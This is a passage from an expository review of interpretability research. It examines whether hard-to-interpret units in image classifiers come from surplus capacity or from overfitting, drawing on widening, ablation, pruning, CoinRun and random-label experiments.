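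Total variation is a poor measure of clarity, as a row of four pixels shows. Let 0 stand for black and 1 for white:

- Stripes (0, 1, 0, 1) have a total variation of 3.
- A single sharp edge (0, 0, 1, 1) has a total variation of 1.
- A blur from black to white (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) also has a total variation of 1.
- Plain grey has a total variation of 0.

This measure ranks a perfect picture of stripes as the least clear of the four images and a blank image as the clearest. A unit that detects fur or honeycomb will tend to score badly because its visualisation is correctly full of fine detail, while a mixed unit whose visualisation shows a smooth cat beside a smooth car will score well. At best, the measure detects the fine-grained noise that spoils some visualisations, so a wide network could have many more mixed units than a thin one without any change in the score.

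The samples were also very small. The last modules of the full-width Inception-v3 have 2,048 channels each, so eight units are about 0.4 per cent of one module. Because Casper and colleagues estimated prunability by silencing random groups of units, they had no list of prunable units to visualise. Their comparison therefore covers typical units in thin and wide networks and does not test whether the prunable units are the ones that are hard to interpret.

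### More detectors in a wider AlexNet

Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes from 256 to 768 units, then used Network Dissection to count the units that matched human concepts. The wider network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the original, but more of its units matched a concept, and those units covered more distinct concepts.

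When Bau and colleagues widened the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, the number of distinct concepts did not significantly increase. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require more. The method's fixed list of concepts might also limit the number.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* adds a version of the network in which every convolutional layer except the first is three times as wide. It was slightly more accurate than the original, and each widened layer contained a larger number of distinct concepts.

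We cannot tell from these counts whether a typical unit became clearer, because neither study reports the share of units that matched a concept. The layer tripled in width, from 256 units to 768, so the number of matching units would also have to triple to keep that share constant. Suppose, using invented figures, that 150 units matched before widening and 380 after. The count would have more than doubled, but the share would have fallen from 59 to 49 per cent.

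The ratio of distinct concepts to units also does not show what share of units match a concept. If the number of concepts stays constant while the layer grows from 768 to 2,048 units, the ratio falls by more than 60 per cent, whether the extra units match nothing or duplicate existing detectors.

Besides changing the width, Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and connected each unit's average activity directly to the class scores. This direct connection may have made training push units more strongly to match something relevant to a scene. They did not compare the wide network with a 256-unit version that had the same final layers, so some of the initial gain may not be due to width.

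Even so, the initial gain is hard to reconcile with a simple overcapacity explanation. If 256 units were already more than the task required, the extra units should not have added new concepts. The levelling off beyond 768 units suggests that surplus capacity may begin somewhere above that width.

### When extra units duplicate old ones

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, examined what extra units do once a network is wide enough to fit all its training images. They kept random groups of units in the last hidden layer, silenced the rest and measured accuracy without retraining. The widest layers had 512 units for a simplified MNIST task and for CIFAR-10, and 1,024 for CIFAR-100.

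Fairly small groups could do the work of the whole layer:

| Task | Units in the layer | Units needed to fit the training images | Approximate number of such groups in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits (MNIST) | 512 | about 50 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | 5 |

CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but needed only about twice as many units. The number of classes is therefore a crude guide to how much capacity a task requires.

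Doimo and colleagues call a group of this size a clone, because it carries almost the same information as the full layer. They could reconstruct the activity of the whole layer from a single clone using weighted sums, and the small errors that remained looked like independent noise. If each clone is a separate noisy estimate of the same features, averaging over more of them should make the network more accurate. Let E(w) be the test error of a group of w units and E∞ the error of an average over 20 separate networks of the widest size. Above the size of one clone, the excess error followed

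E(w) − E∞ ∝ 1/√w

so making the group four times as large roughly halved the excess.

On this account, a layer first uses extra units to represent new features. Beyond a certain width, it copies existing features instead of fitting irrelevant details of the training images. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) repeats the result and suggests it may explain why a very wide network can fit every training image and still do well on new ones.

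Clones can form whether or not their individual units are clear. A layer of 500 units might contain ten clear detectors with 50 copies of each. A large enough random group would then include all ten, and every unit would make sense. Alternatively, every unit might be a different mixture of the same ten features. A large enough group would still carry all the information, but no unit would make sense alone. Doimo and colleagues tested groups of units, so their results fit either arrangement.

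Clones formed only when the network fit all its training images and was trained with weight decay. A wide layer trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay did not divide into clones. Widening only the last layer also failed to produce clones if the rest of the network was too narrow to fit the training images.

The networks trained on ImageNet did not meet the first condition. Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet50 with up to 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, four times the standard number. The widest version still misclassified about 8 per cent of its training images, and they found no clones. They conclude that even 8,192 units are too few to represent all the relevant features of ImageNet more than once.

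This is strong evidence against one form of the overcapacity explanation for ImageNet classifiers. If such a wide layer has no room for a second copy of its features, the 832 channels entering GoogLeNet's layer 5a probably don't either. Casper and colleagues found prunable units in ImageNet networks, but a network can tolerate losing some units without containing two complete versions of a layer. They also found that redundancy on ImageNet grew only about as fast as the network, which is consistent with the absence of clones.

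### When whole layers become alike

Spare capacity can also show up across layers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and compared every layer in a network with every other layer. For each layer, they recorded how similarly it responded to each pair of images, then scored how well these patterns of similarity agreed between two layers, from 0 to 1.

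Nguyen and colleagues found that long runs of consecutive layers in wide or deep networks had almost the same pattern, which they call block structure. Small networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 didn't have it, but it appeared in progressively narrower networks as the researchers reduced the number of training images. Block structure therefore depends on how large a network is relative to its training data, rather than on its absolute size.

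Within a block, one direction accounted for most of the variation in each layer's activity, and the layers passed this direction along with little change. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from the layers' activity, the block structure almost disappeared. They also trained simple classifiers on each layer's activity, which became steadily more accurate with depth in networks without a block but hardly improved inside a block. Deleting parts from the middle of a block, while keeping the shortcut connections that bypass them, had little effect on test accuracy.

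These layers seem a likely place to find unclear units. If one direction dominates a layer, many units may follow it closely and respond most strongly to similar dataset examples. The content of a block also differed between networks that started from different random weights, while layers outside the block were fairly similar. If training can produce any of several dominant directions, the one it produces may not have to be one that people recognise.

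But the comparison cannot show whether the units are clear, because the similarity measure gives the same result if a layer's activity is rotated, and rotation can turn clear units into unclear ones. Training on less data may also increase overfitting, so block structure in those networks may not be due to spare capacity alone.

### The same network with another task

Changing the task can test capacity without changing the network. If unclear units are surplus, a more demanding task should use more of them. The Network Dissection studies compared AlexNets trained on ImageNet (1,000 classes, mainly objects) and Places365 (365 classes of scenes). Units in the last convolutional layer of the scene network matched more distinct concepts, although that network had fewer than half as many classes.

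Bau and colleagues suggest that learning to classify scenes encourages object detectors because each scene contains several kinds of object. Detecting beds and lamps, for example, helps a network recognise a bedroom. A task may therefore produce interpretable units because the features useful for it have names, regardless of how much capacity the task uses.

The list of concepts also favours the scene network. It includes 468 kinds of scene and many objects commonly found in scenes, but far fewer of the distinctions that ImageNet requires. A unit that distinguishes two dog breeds, for example, would at best be labelled "dog", as would every other unit that distinguishes breeds.

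What a network learns to detect depends on its training task. The studies also examined AlexNets that learned without human labels, from tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, predicting the sound that accompanies a video or restoring colour to a grey image. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The one that restored colour had almost no colour detectors, because its input had no colour. In contrast, a ResNet18 trained to help write captions developed many object detectors.

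*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* also tracked individual units in an AlexNet that was trained on ImageNet and then on Places365. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept the same concept and 117 changed. One unit changed from white dogs to waterfalls, and two others changed from dogs to horses and cows respectively. For all but eight of the changed units, the new concept resembled the old one in some way, such as in shape, texture or colour. In the opposite direction, from scenes to ImageNet, 135 units kept their concept.

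This persistence could be another source of unclear units. A unit that still responds to white fur while it learns to detect waterfalls would look mixed, even in a network with neither too many units nor too few. The researchers did not report how many units were in this state when training ended, and ordinary training on a single task may leave fewer of them. Some units did change concept during ordinary training, though, including one that responded to roads before it became a car detector.

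### Why the width experiments disagree

The three studies that judged individual units at different widths changed different layers and measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers widened | How they judged the units | Result in the wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilboa and Gur-Ari | Last hidden layer on MNIST, all layers on CIFAR-10 | By eye, from images of random units | Units less clear |
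| Casper and colleagues | All layers, on ImageNet | Smoothness of visualisations for eight units per layer | No consistent difference |
| Bau and colleagues | Last convolutional layer, on scenes | Number of units matching a listed concept | More matching units and, up to 768 units, more distinct concepts |

Part of the conflict may arise because a random sample estimates the share of units that are clear, whereas Network Dissection counts them. Both results would be correct if widening a layer added some clear units but proportionally more unclear ones, because the count of detectors would rise while the share of clear units in a sample fell.

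The layers also differed in how much spare capacity they had to begin with. Twenty units are enough for MNIST, so nearly all the units in a layer of 2,048 are extra. AlexNet's 256-unit layer seems to have been too small for the scene task, because widening it added concepts. Adding units might therefore improve clarity while a layer has too few, and reduce it or have no effect once there are no more useful features to learn. If so, there is no reason to expect a single trend across all widths, and the few widths that researchers compared could easily fall on opposite sides of the turning point.

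Differences in training may also matter. Doimo and colleagues found that a wide layer divided into clones only when trained with weight decay. Gilboa and Gur-Ari do not list weight decay among their training settings. If they did not use it, their extra units may have become unclear partly because the layer was not pushed to duplicate its existing features. Training the same MNIST networks with and without weight decay would test this.

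The overcapacity explanation is best supported on small tasks, where the extra units are unnecessary and individual units look harder to interpret. It has much less support on ImageNet, where most of the puzzling units were found. Casper and colleagues showed that wider ImageNet networks also have more prunable units, but neither they nor the other researchers checked whether the units a network can spare are the ones people cannot interpret.

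## Experiments that delete units or prune weights

If unclear units are surplus, deleting them should harm a network's performance only slightly, and less than deleting clear ones. Researchers have deleted units from many image classifiers, but they have mostly compared units that favour one class with units that don't, which is not the same as comparing clear units with unclear ones. Others have pruned weights while keeping all the units. Both kinds of experiment are relevant to the overcapacity explanation, but neither tests it directly.

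### How ablation works

Researchers call the deletion of a unit ablation. The usual procedure is:

1. Measure the trained network's accuracy on images that it did not see in training.
2. Hold the unit's activity at zero for every image and leave the rest of the network as it is. For a channel, this means zero at every position.
3. Run the same images again, without retraining, and record how much accuracy falls.
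4. Restore the unit and test the next one, or leave it out and delete more.

Instead of setting a unit to zero, experimenters can hold it at its average activity, which also stops it from carrying information about the image. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that this did more damage than zeroing in networks trained on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that many units are inactive on most images, so later layers receive zeros more often than average values. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zeroing neurons and giving them activity from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

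### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues mainly compared networks that generalise with networks that memorise, but they also asked whether units that respond mostly to one class matter more than others. They studied a fully connected network with two hidden layers for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

For each unit, they averaged its activity over the test images of each class. Let μ_max be the highest of these class averages and μ_rest the average over all the other classes. The unit's class selectivity is

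(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. If a unit's average activity is 3 for cats and 1 for everything else, it scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5.

They then deleted units one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. On MNIST, selectivity and damage had a correlation of only 0.095, and deleting many of the highly selective units made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so deleting a selective unit tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. On ImageNet, too, selective units were no more important than others.

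If the unselective units were the unclear ones, this would count heavily against the overcapacity explanation. But class selectivity is not the same as being interpretable. Consider three imaginary units in a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

| Unit | Responds equally to | Class selectivity | Easy to interpret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel detector | Cars and trucks | 0.8 | Yes |
| Mixed unit | Cats and cars | 0.8 | No |
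| Curve detector | All ten classes | 0 | Yes |

For each of the first two units, the highest class average is 1 and the average over the other nine classes is 1/9, so both score (1 − 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.8. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish between them, and it gives the curve detector the lowest possible score. With ImageNet's thousand classes, a unit that responded equally to one kind of cat and one kind of car would score 0.998.

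Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their result may not extend to it. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) do not distinguish feature selectivity from class selectivity. They call units with high class selectivity "interpretable" and conclude that interpretable units are not critical to generalisation.

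At least one study of a simpler property found the opposite. Ukita (2018), as described in *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), measured how strongly each unit preferred edges at a particular angle, and found that deleting units with a strong preference harmed accuracy more than deleting units with a weak one. A strong preference for one angle is closer to what people mean by a clear unit, though a unit without one might still clearly detect something else, such as a colour.

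### Losses on single classes

Average accuracy can hide severe damage to a few classes. If a network has 365 classes and one of them loses 23 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 points. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore recorded the drop in accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places365.

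In the AlexNet trained on scenes, deleting a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Deleting a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

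Some of these losses must be due to chance, because the worst of 365 class results will look bad even if the unit has no special role in that class. To check this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activity, deleted random directions instead of units, and reversed the rotation. Deleting random directions did less damage to the worst-hit classes than deleting units did, even though chance affected both results in the same way.

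Zhou and colleagues also compared the damage from removing each unit with how well the unit matched a human concept in Network Dissection, which is a more direct measure of clarity than class selectivity. Removing better-matched units tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class but slightly less to overall accuracy. The overcapacity explanation predicts that removing poorly matched units will do less damage on both measures. Instead, these units seem to make small contributions to many classes. The overall effects are tiny, however, since removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by no more than 1 point.

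In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) deleted groups of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they used training images to rank the units by how much deleting each one alone reduced the network's ability to tell that kind from all the others. They then measured the effect of deleting groups of units on new images. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

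| Units deleted | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Other classes behaved similarly. Deleting the 20 units most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0 per cent, while deleting the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points. Almost any unit is therefore dispensable for some class. The network still needs the 492 units that hardly matter for ski resorts to recognise almost all the other classes, so those units are not surplus.

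Bau and colleagues then counted how many classes had each unit among their four most important. Units important to many classes matched human concepts better than units important to only one class or none. Of all these results, this comes closest to what the overcapacity explanation predicts, but the support is weak. A unit can miss the top four for every class and still be useful. For ski resorts, deleting the units ranked 5th to 20th lowered accuracy by another 10.5 points. A unit that matters to only one class may also detect something too specialised to be among the 1,825 concepts on the list.

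### Why deleting one unit at a time is misleading

Suppose a network has to tell cars from dogs, and that it has two identical wheel detectors, A and B. Each has an activity of 1 if the picture contains a wheel and 0 if it does not. The score for "car" is A + B, the score for "dog" is always 0.5, and the higher score wins. For a picture of a car with its wheels showing:

| Deleted | Score for "car" | Score for "dog" | Answer |
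|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.5 | Car |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | Car |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | Car |
| A and B | 0 | 0.5 | Dog |

Deleting either of the two copies alone does no harm, so a test that deletes one unit at a time would count both as surplus. But only one is surplus, because deleting both makes the network classify every car as a dog. With ten copies, the test would count all ten as surplus, although the network requires one.

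Copies could also distort a comparison between clear and unclear units. If clear units tend to have more copies, deleting them one at a time will do less damage and make them look less important than they are. VGG-16 does contain several units that match the same concept, such as "airplane" or "head". According to Leavitt and Morcos, when Amjad and others deleted units one at a time in 2018, they confirmed that selective units mattered no more than others, but when they deleted units cumulatively, selectivity appeared to be useful.

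The same effect can occur without exact copies. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout on its last convolutional layer, which silenced half of the layer's units at each training step, so no class could depend on one unit. Deleting any single unit after training did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer units matched a human concept. Although the overcapacity explanation would predict both changes, they occurred because training had spread the information across the layer, and the network was still using it. Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, yet here it made units harder to interpret.

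Language models have the same problem. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that silencing a readable unit hardly changed the model's predictions, because many other units carried the same feature. It recommends deleting the feature's direction, which removes the feature from all the units at once. This is difficult for a unit that resists interpretation in an image classifier, because nobody knows which feature to remove.

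Deleting a single unit can also exaggerate its importance, as it would in Casper and colleagues' example of redundant units whose large output weights balance one another.

### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos avoided deletion altogether by changing how the network learns. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

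A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. The penalty or reward applies from the start of training, so the test does not remove units the network already depends on. Each version was trained 20 times from different random starts.

In a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a penalty that cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Cutting selectivity to 0.12 left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward tested lowered the accuracy of ResNet18 significantly, and the largest reduced it to about 25 per cent.

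The penalty applied only to single units, so selectivity in the penalised networks might have shifted to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the weighted combinations with the highest class selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity stayed much the same. Class information near the output may therefore have remained available in combinations even though single units no longer showed it.

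These results rule out the idea that only selective units contribute to classification. A network in which nearly every unit is unselective still classifies about as well, so it must be relying on those units. But Leavitt and Morcos did not check whether people could interpret the units. A network penalised for detecting classes might develop clear detectors of textures and parts, or mixed units that respond a little to everything.

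### Pruning weights from ResNet-50

Pruning shrinks a trained network by removing the parts that matter least. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, asked how pruning affects the number of interpretable units. They considered three possibilities. Surplus weights might obscure what the units do, in which case pruning would make them clearer. The network might need its extra weights to represent concepts separately, in which case pruning would make units less clear. Or pruning might make no difference until it harmed accuracy.

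"Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks" reports an experiment on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet from three different random starts. Each network was pruned in rounds. Each round removed the 20 per cent of remaining weights that were closest to zero, reset the others to the values they had held early in training, and trained the network again. Network Dissection was then used to count the interpretable units among 2,048 in the last group of layers, with an overlap score of 0.05 as the threshold.

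Accuracy and the number of interpretable units both held steady for eight rounds of pruning, which left 16.8 per cent (0.8⁸) of the weights. Both then began to fall. With 10 per cent of the weights left, accuracy was about 1 point lower, and it dropped more steeply after that. Detectors of objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than detectors of simpler things. After pruning had removed 89 per cent of the weights, nearly 80 per cent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 per cent of those still matched the same concept.

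The network's spare weights therefore did not explain why its other units were unclear. If they had, pruning them should have increased the number of interpretable units. But the experiment does not test whether the network has surplus units, because pruning weights leaves every unit in place. A unit that takes input from 512 channels through a 3 by 3 window has 4,608 incoming weights. If pruning leaves 16.8 per cent of them, the unit still has about 774, more than enough to respond to something. Those layers had 2,048 units both before and after pruning, so any surplus units were still in the count.

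Removing whole units would be a better test, and Frankle and Bau describe two possible outcomes. The network might have to fit its features into fewer units and become less interpretable. Alternatively, if the removed units were never needed, the number of interpretable units would stay the same and their share would rise, as the overcapacity explanation predicts. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) reports removing enough neurons to shrink networks to between 40 and 70 per cent of their original size without a major loss of performance, and Casper and colleagues found that wider networks have more prunable units. Both results show that some units are surplus, but not that the surplus units are the ones that are hard to interpret.

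### Recent pruning studies

Most later studies also find that removing weights does not make units easier to interpret. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Researchers usually retrain a network after pruning to recover its accuracy, but retraining may itself change the units. Zhang therefore also retrained an unpruned copy, a control that earlier studies lacked.

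For each class, Zhang took the 50 units in the last block that most influenced the class score and measured how well each one separated that class from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.853 in the original network, 0.773 in the copy that was only retrained, and 0.791 in the network that had also lost 70 per cent of its weights. Most of the change came from retraining, and the slight gain from pruning reversed in a second transformer. This is another measure of class selectivity, and it covers only influential units, so it provides little evidence about units that might be surplus.

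Pruning did make the networks more fragile. When Zhang held a random tenth of a network's internal activations at their averages, the unpruned network kept 76 per cent of its accuracy. Networks that had lost 70 per cent of their weights kept about half of their accuracy, and those that had lost 90 per cent kept almost none. Pruning had evidently removed some kind of spare capacity, but the units were no easier to interpret than those in the unpruned network.

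Heavy pruning may even increase mixing. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that light and moderate pruning kept concepts distinct, while aggressive pruning merged dissimilar visual patterns even though accuracy held up. One would expect this if a shortage of capacity causes mixing. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) reports "sweet spots" at which pruned networks were more interpretable, but this was judged from maps of which pixels influenced a decision, not from single units.

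### What a decisive experiment would compare

A direct test of the overcapacity explanation would delete unclear units and clear units from the same network and compare the damage:

1. Sort the units by how well people or a program can predict their responses to ordinary images, as well as to the images that excite them most.
2. Match each unclear unit with a clear one from the same layer that has similar average activity and similar total weight. Zhou and colleagues found that units with larger weights do more damage when deleted, whatever they respond to.
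3. Delete larger and larger groups of each kind, along with random groups, so that copies cannot hide the damage.
4. Measure the loss for every class, on both training images and new ones.
5. Retrain the reduced networks briefly, to see whether the remaining units can take over.

If unclear units are surplus, deleting them should do less damage than deleting the same number of clear units, however many are deleted, and the network should recover easily. Greater damage on training images than on new ones would suggest overfitting instead. If deleting unclear units harms several unrelated classes, that would suggest the network has too few units.

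No 2025 or 2026 study of an image classifier seems to have made this comparison, though some studies of other kinds of network have made similar ones. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines how the language model GPT-2 distinguishes the senses of words such as "bank". Deleting neurons that respond to one sense lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, from an average of 73 per cent, while deleting neurons that don't distinguish the senses lowered it by less than 1 point. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that deleting class-specific neurons in an audio model did more harm than deleting random ones. Both studies chose neurons for their connection to the task being tested, so the others could still be important for something else.

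The sorting in the first step is now feasible for large vision models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for units that respond similarly in independently trained networks. For each of several hundred units, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated the unit most strongly and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. As models got larger, the share of units that passed this test rose among those with a counterpart in another network and fell among the rest. Doubling the number of units multiplied the number with counterparts by only about 1.4 to 1.6, so these units made up a smaller share of larger models. Dravid and colleagues attribute this pattern to a shortage of units, but a growing surplus could also produce it. Deleting matched groups of units with and without counterparts would help to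 decide between these explanations, provided that the sorting also took the units' weaker responses into account.

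## Experiments with little data, random labels and long training

If overfitting makes units unclear, a network should have more unclear units when it does much better on its training images than on new ones. Researchers can widen this gap by training a network on very few examples or by giving it random labels, which it can only memorise. They can also check whether units become less clear during a long training run, as the network fits its training images more closely. The most direct experiment varied the amount of training data, but it used a network that plays a video game, not an image classifier.

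### Fewer levels of a video game

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies to reach a coin at the end of each level. A program generates the levels at random, so a network can train on an unlimited number of them. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network to play the game by trial and error. The network passes each frame, a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, through five convolutional layers. It then chooses an action and estimates how likely the character is to reach the coin, giving more weight to reaching it quickly.

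The researchers trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels, ranging from 100 levels to 100,000, and tested them on new levels. They then looked for interpretable features in each network:

1. They took the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. Interpretable features had been much harder to find in the other layers.
2. For thousands of frames, they calculated how much each channel raised or lowered the estimate of success at each position.
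3. They reduced these contributions to eight directions by matrix factorisation, which summarises a large table of numbers as a few recurring patterns.
4. Two of the researchers independently scored each direction on whether it consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense.

The table gives averages over the two networks and, for the last two columns, over both raters.

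| Levels in training | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% | 54% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
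| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% | 70% and 96% |

Overall, features became much easier to interpret as the gap between training and new levels closed. But between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the share of interpretable features fell slightly even though the gap narrowed from 37 to 25 percentage points. This dip may be noise, because it depends on a single rating of 53 per cent for a 100-level network that the other rater scored at 9 per cent. Without that rating, the average for 100 levels would be 9 per cent. Most of the improvement in interpretability came between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, where the gap shrank from 25 points to 2.

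The networks trained on 100 levels also failed as one would expect from overfitting. One of them seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level, and its features followed background objects unrelated to success. In a network that generalised well, by contrast, the features did what their descriptions suggested. When the researchers removed the direction for buzzsaws, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other kinds of failure hardly changed.

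The ratings are less reliable than the completion figures. The raters did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because a network that has memorised its levels produces unusually smooth estimates. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. The researchers call the results "primarily illustrative".

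The features were directions rather than units, although most lay close to a single channel. A more serious problem is that a network that only has to play 100 levels has less to represent, so more of its 32 channels may be surplus. The experiment therefore changed spare capacity and overfitting together, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they trained classifiers on fewer images. Repeating the experiment with narrower networks for the smaller sets of levels would help separate the two.

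### The diversity hypothesis

The CoinRun researchers explain their results with the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually learn features people can understand at a given level of abstraction "if and only if the training distribution is diverse ..." at that level. They base the "only if" part on the idea that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general, and that a network doesn't need to learn general features when its data is uniform. They are less confident in the "if" part, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

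The phrase "level of abstraction" matters because CoinRun varies in only some respects. It rearranges walls, enemies and obstacles, but it draws them from a handful of pictures and never changes the rules. The hypothesis therefore predicts clear features for objects and unclear ones for anything simpler or more abstract. The researchers found roughly this pattern. The early layers seemed to contain mostly memorised arrangements of colour, and the late layers contained hard-to-decipher mixtures of object combinations.

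These unclear features are hard to explain by overfitting, because they occurred in a network that completed about 99 per cent of new levels and did not produce a gap between training and test results. The new levels contain the same few pictures as the training levels, so a feature tied to those pictures works equally well on both. A unit can therefore depend on peculiarities of its training data without being overfitted in the usual sense. ImageNet's test photographs were collected in much the same way as its training photographs, so testing on them might also miss such units, and pictures from a different source would be a better test.

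Even on the network that generalised well, feature visualisation produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. The researchers tried shifting the image by different amounts between steps, penalising extreme colours, choosing other optimisation targets and retraining the network on a version of the game with more varied pictures, but none of these changes helped. Yet dataset examples from one of the same layers showed coins, buzzsaws, the edges of boxes and the ends of platforms. The researchers suspect that the network recognises objects from small groups of pixels, a shortcut that works on frames from the game but behaves unpredictably on other images. If so, a lack of variety in the training data can make a unit look unclear in visualisations even when its response to real images is easy to describe.

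One of the directions was also mixed, responding both to coins and to a white square in the top left corner of the frame that indicates how fast the character is moving. Coins never appear in the left half of the frame, so later layers could distinguish the two by position. This is an example of features that can share a unit because they never occur in the same place, and it arose in a network with almost no gap between training and test results.

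The researchers still consider the diversity hypothesis "highly unproven" and ask whether it holds outside games. An image classifier is trained on far more varied images than a CoinRun agent, and it learns from labels instead of rewards. An equivalent experiment would be to train the same classifier on increasing numbers of photographs and score its units for interpretability each time.

### Networks that memorise random labels

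Random labels produce the most extreme overfitting, because a network can fit them only by memorising its training images.

Morcos and colleagues shuffled different fractions of the labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and trained networks until they fitted nearly all the training images. They then deleted larger and larger random groups of units and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster than those trained on true labels, although more shuffling did not always lead to a faster drop. Adding random noise to all the units of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had a similar effect.

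Morcos and colleagues suggest that a list of arbitrary answers takes more space to store than a general rule. A memorising network therefore uses more of its capacity, and deleting units at random is more likely to remove something it needs. This distinguishes overfitting from overcapacity, because an overfitted network should have few units to spare, whereas the overcapacity explanation requires many. The suggestion also agrees with the finding by Casper and colleagues that the number of prunable units did not grow faster than the network in a ResNet56 trained on random labels.

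The pattern also appears when the labels are true. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, varying only the random start, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five networks that were most accurate on new images withstood deletion better than the five that were least accurate. Across 192 networks with other training settings, resistance to deletion and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.914.

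Memorising more images also requires a wider network. *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) trained small convolutional networks to memorise random labels for different fractions of CIFAR-10. The width needed grew roughly as the number of images to the power of 0.4, so sixteen times as many images required a network about three times as wide.

Attri and Guth also compared 20 networks that had memorised the same random labels from different random starts. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but made confident, contradictory predictions on new images, where networks trained on true labels mostly agreed. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) had compared what different networks learn and reached a similar conclusion, which they summarised as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize".

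If memorising depends on the random start, an overfitted unit should have no counterpart in another network trained on the same images from a different random start. Dravid and colleagues found that units without counterparts were less often interpretable, and that their share grew with model size. Some of those units could be overfitted. But superposition could also leave units without counterparts, because the features that share a unit may be grouped differently in each network. A missing counterpart is therefore not enough to show that a unit is overfitted.

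### What survives in a memorising network

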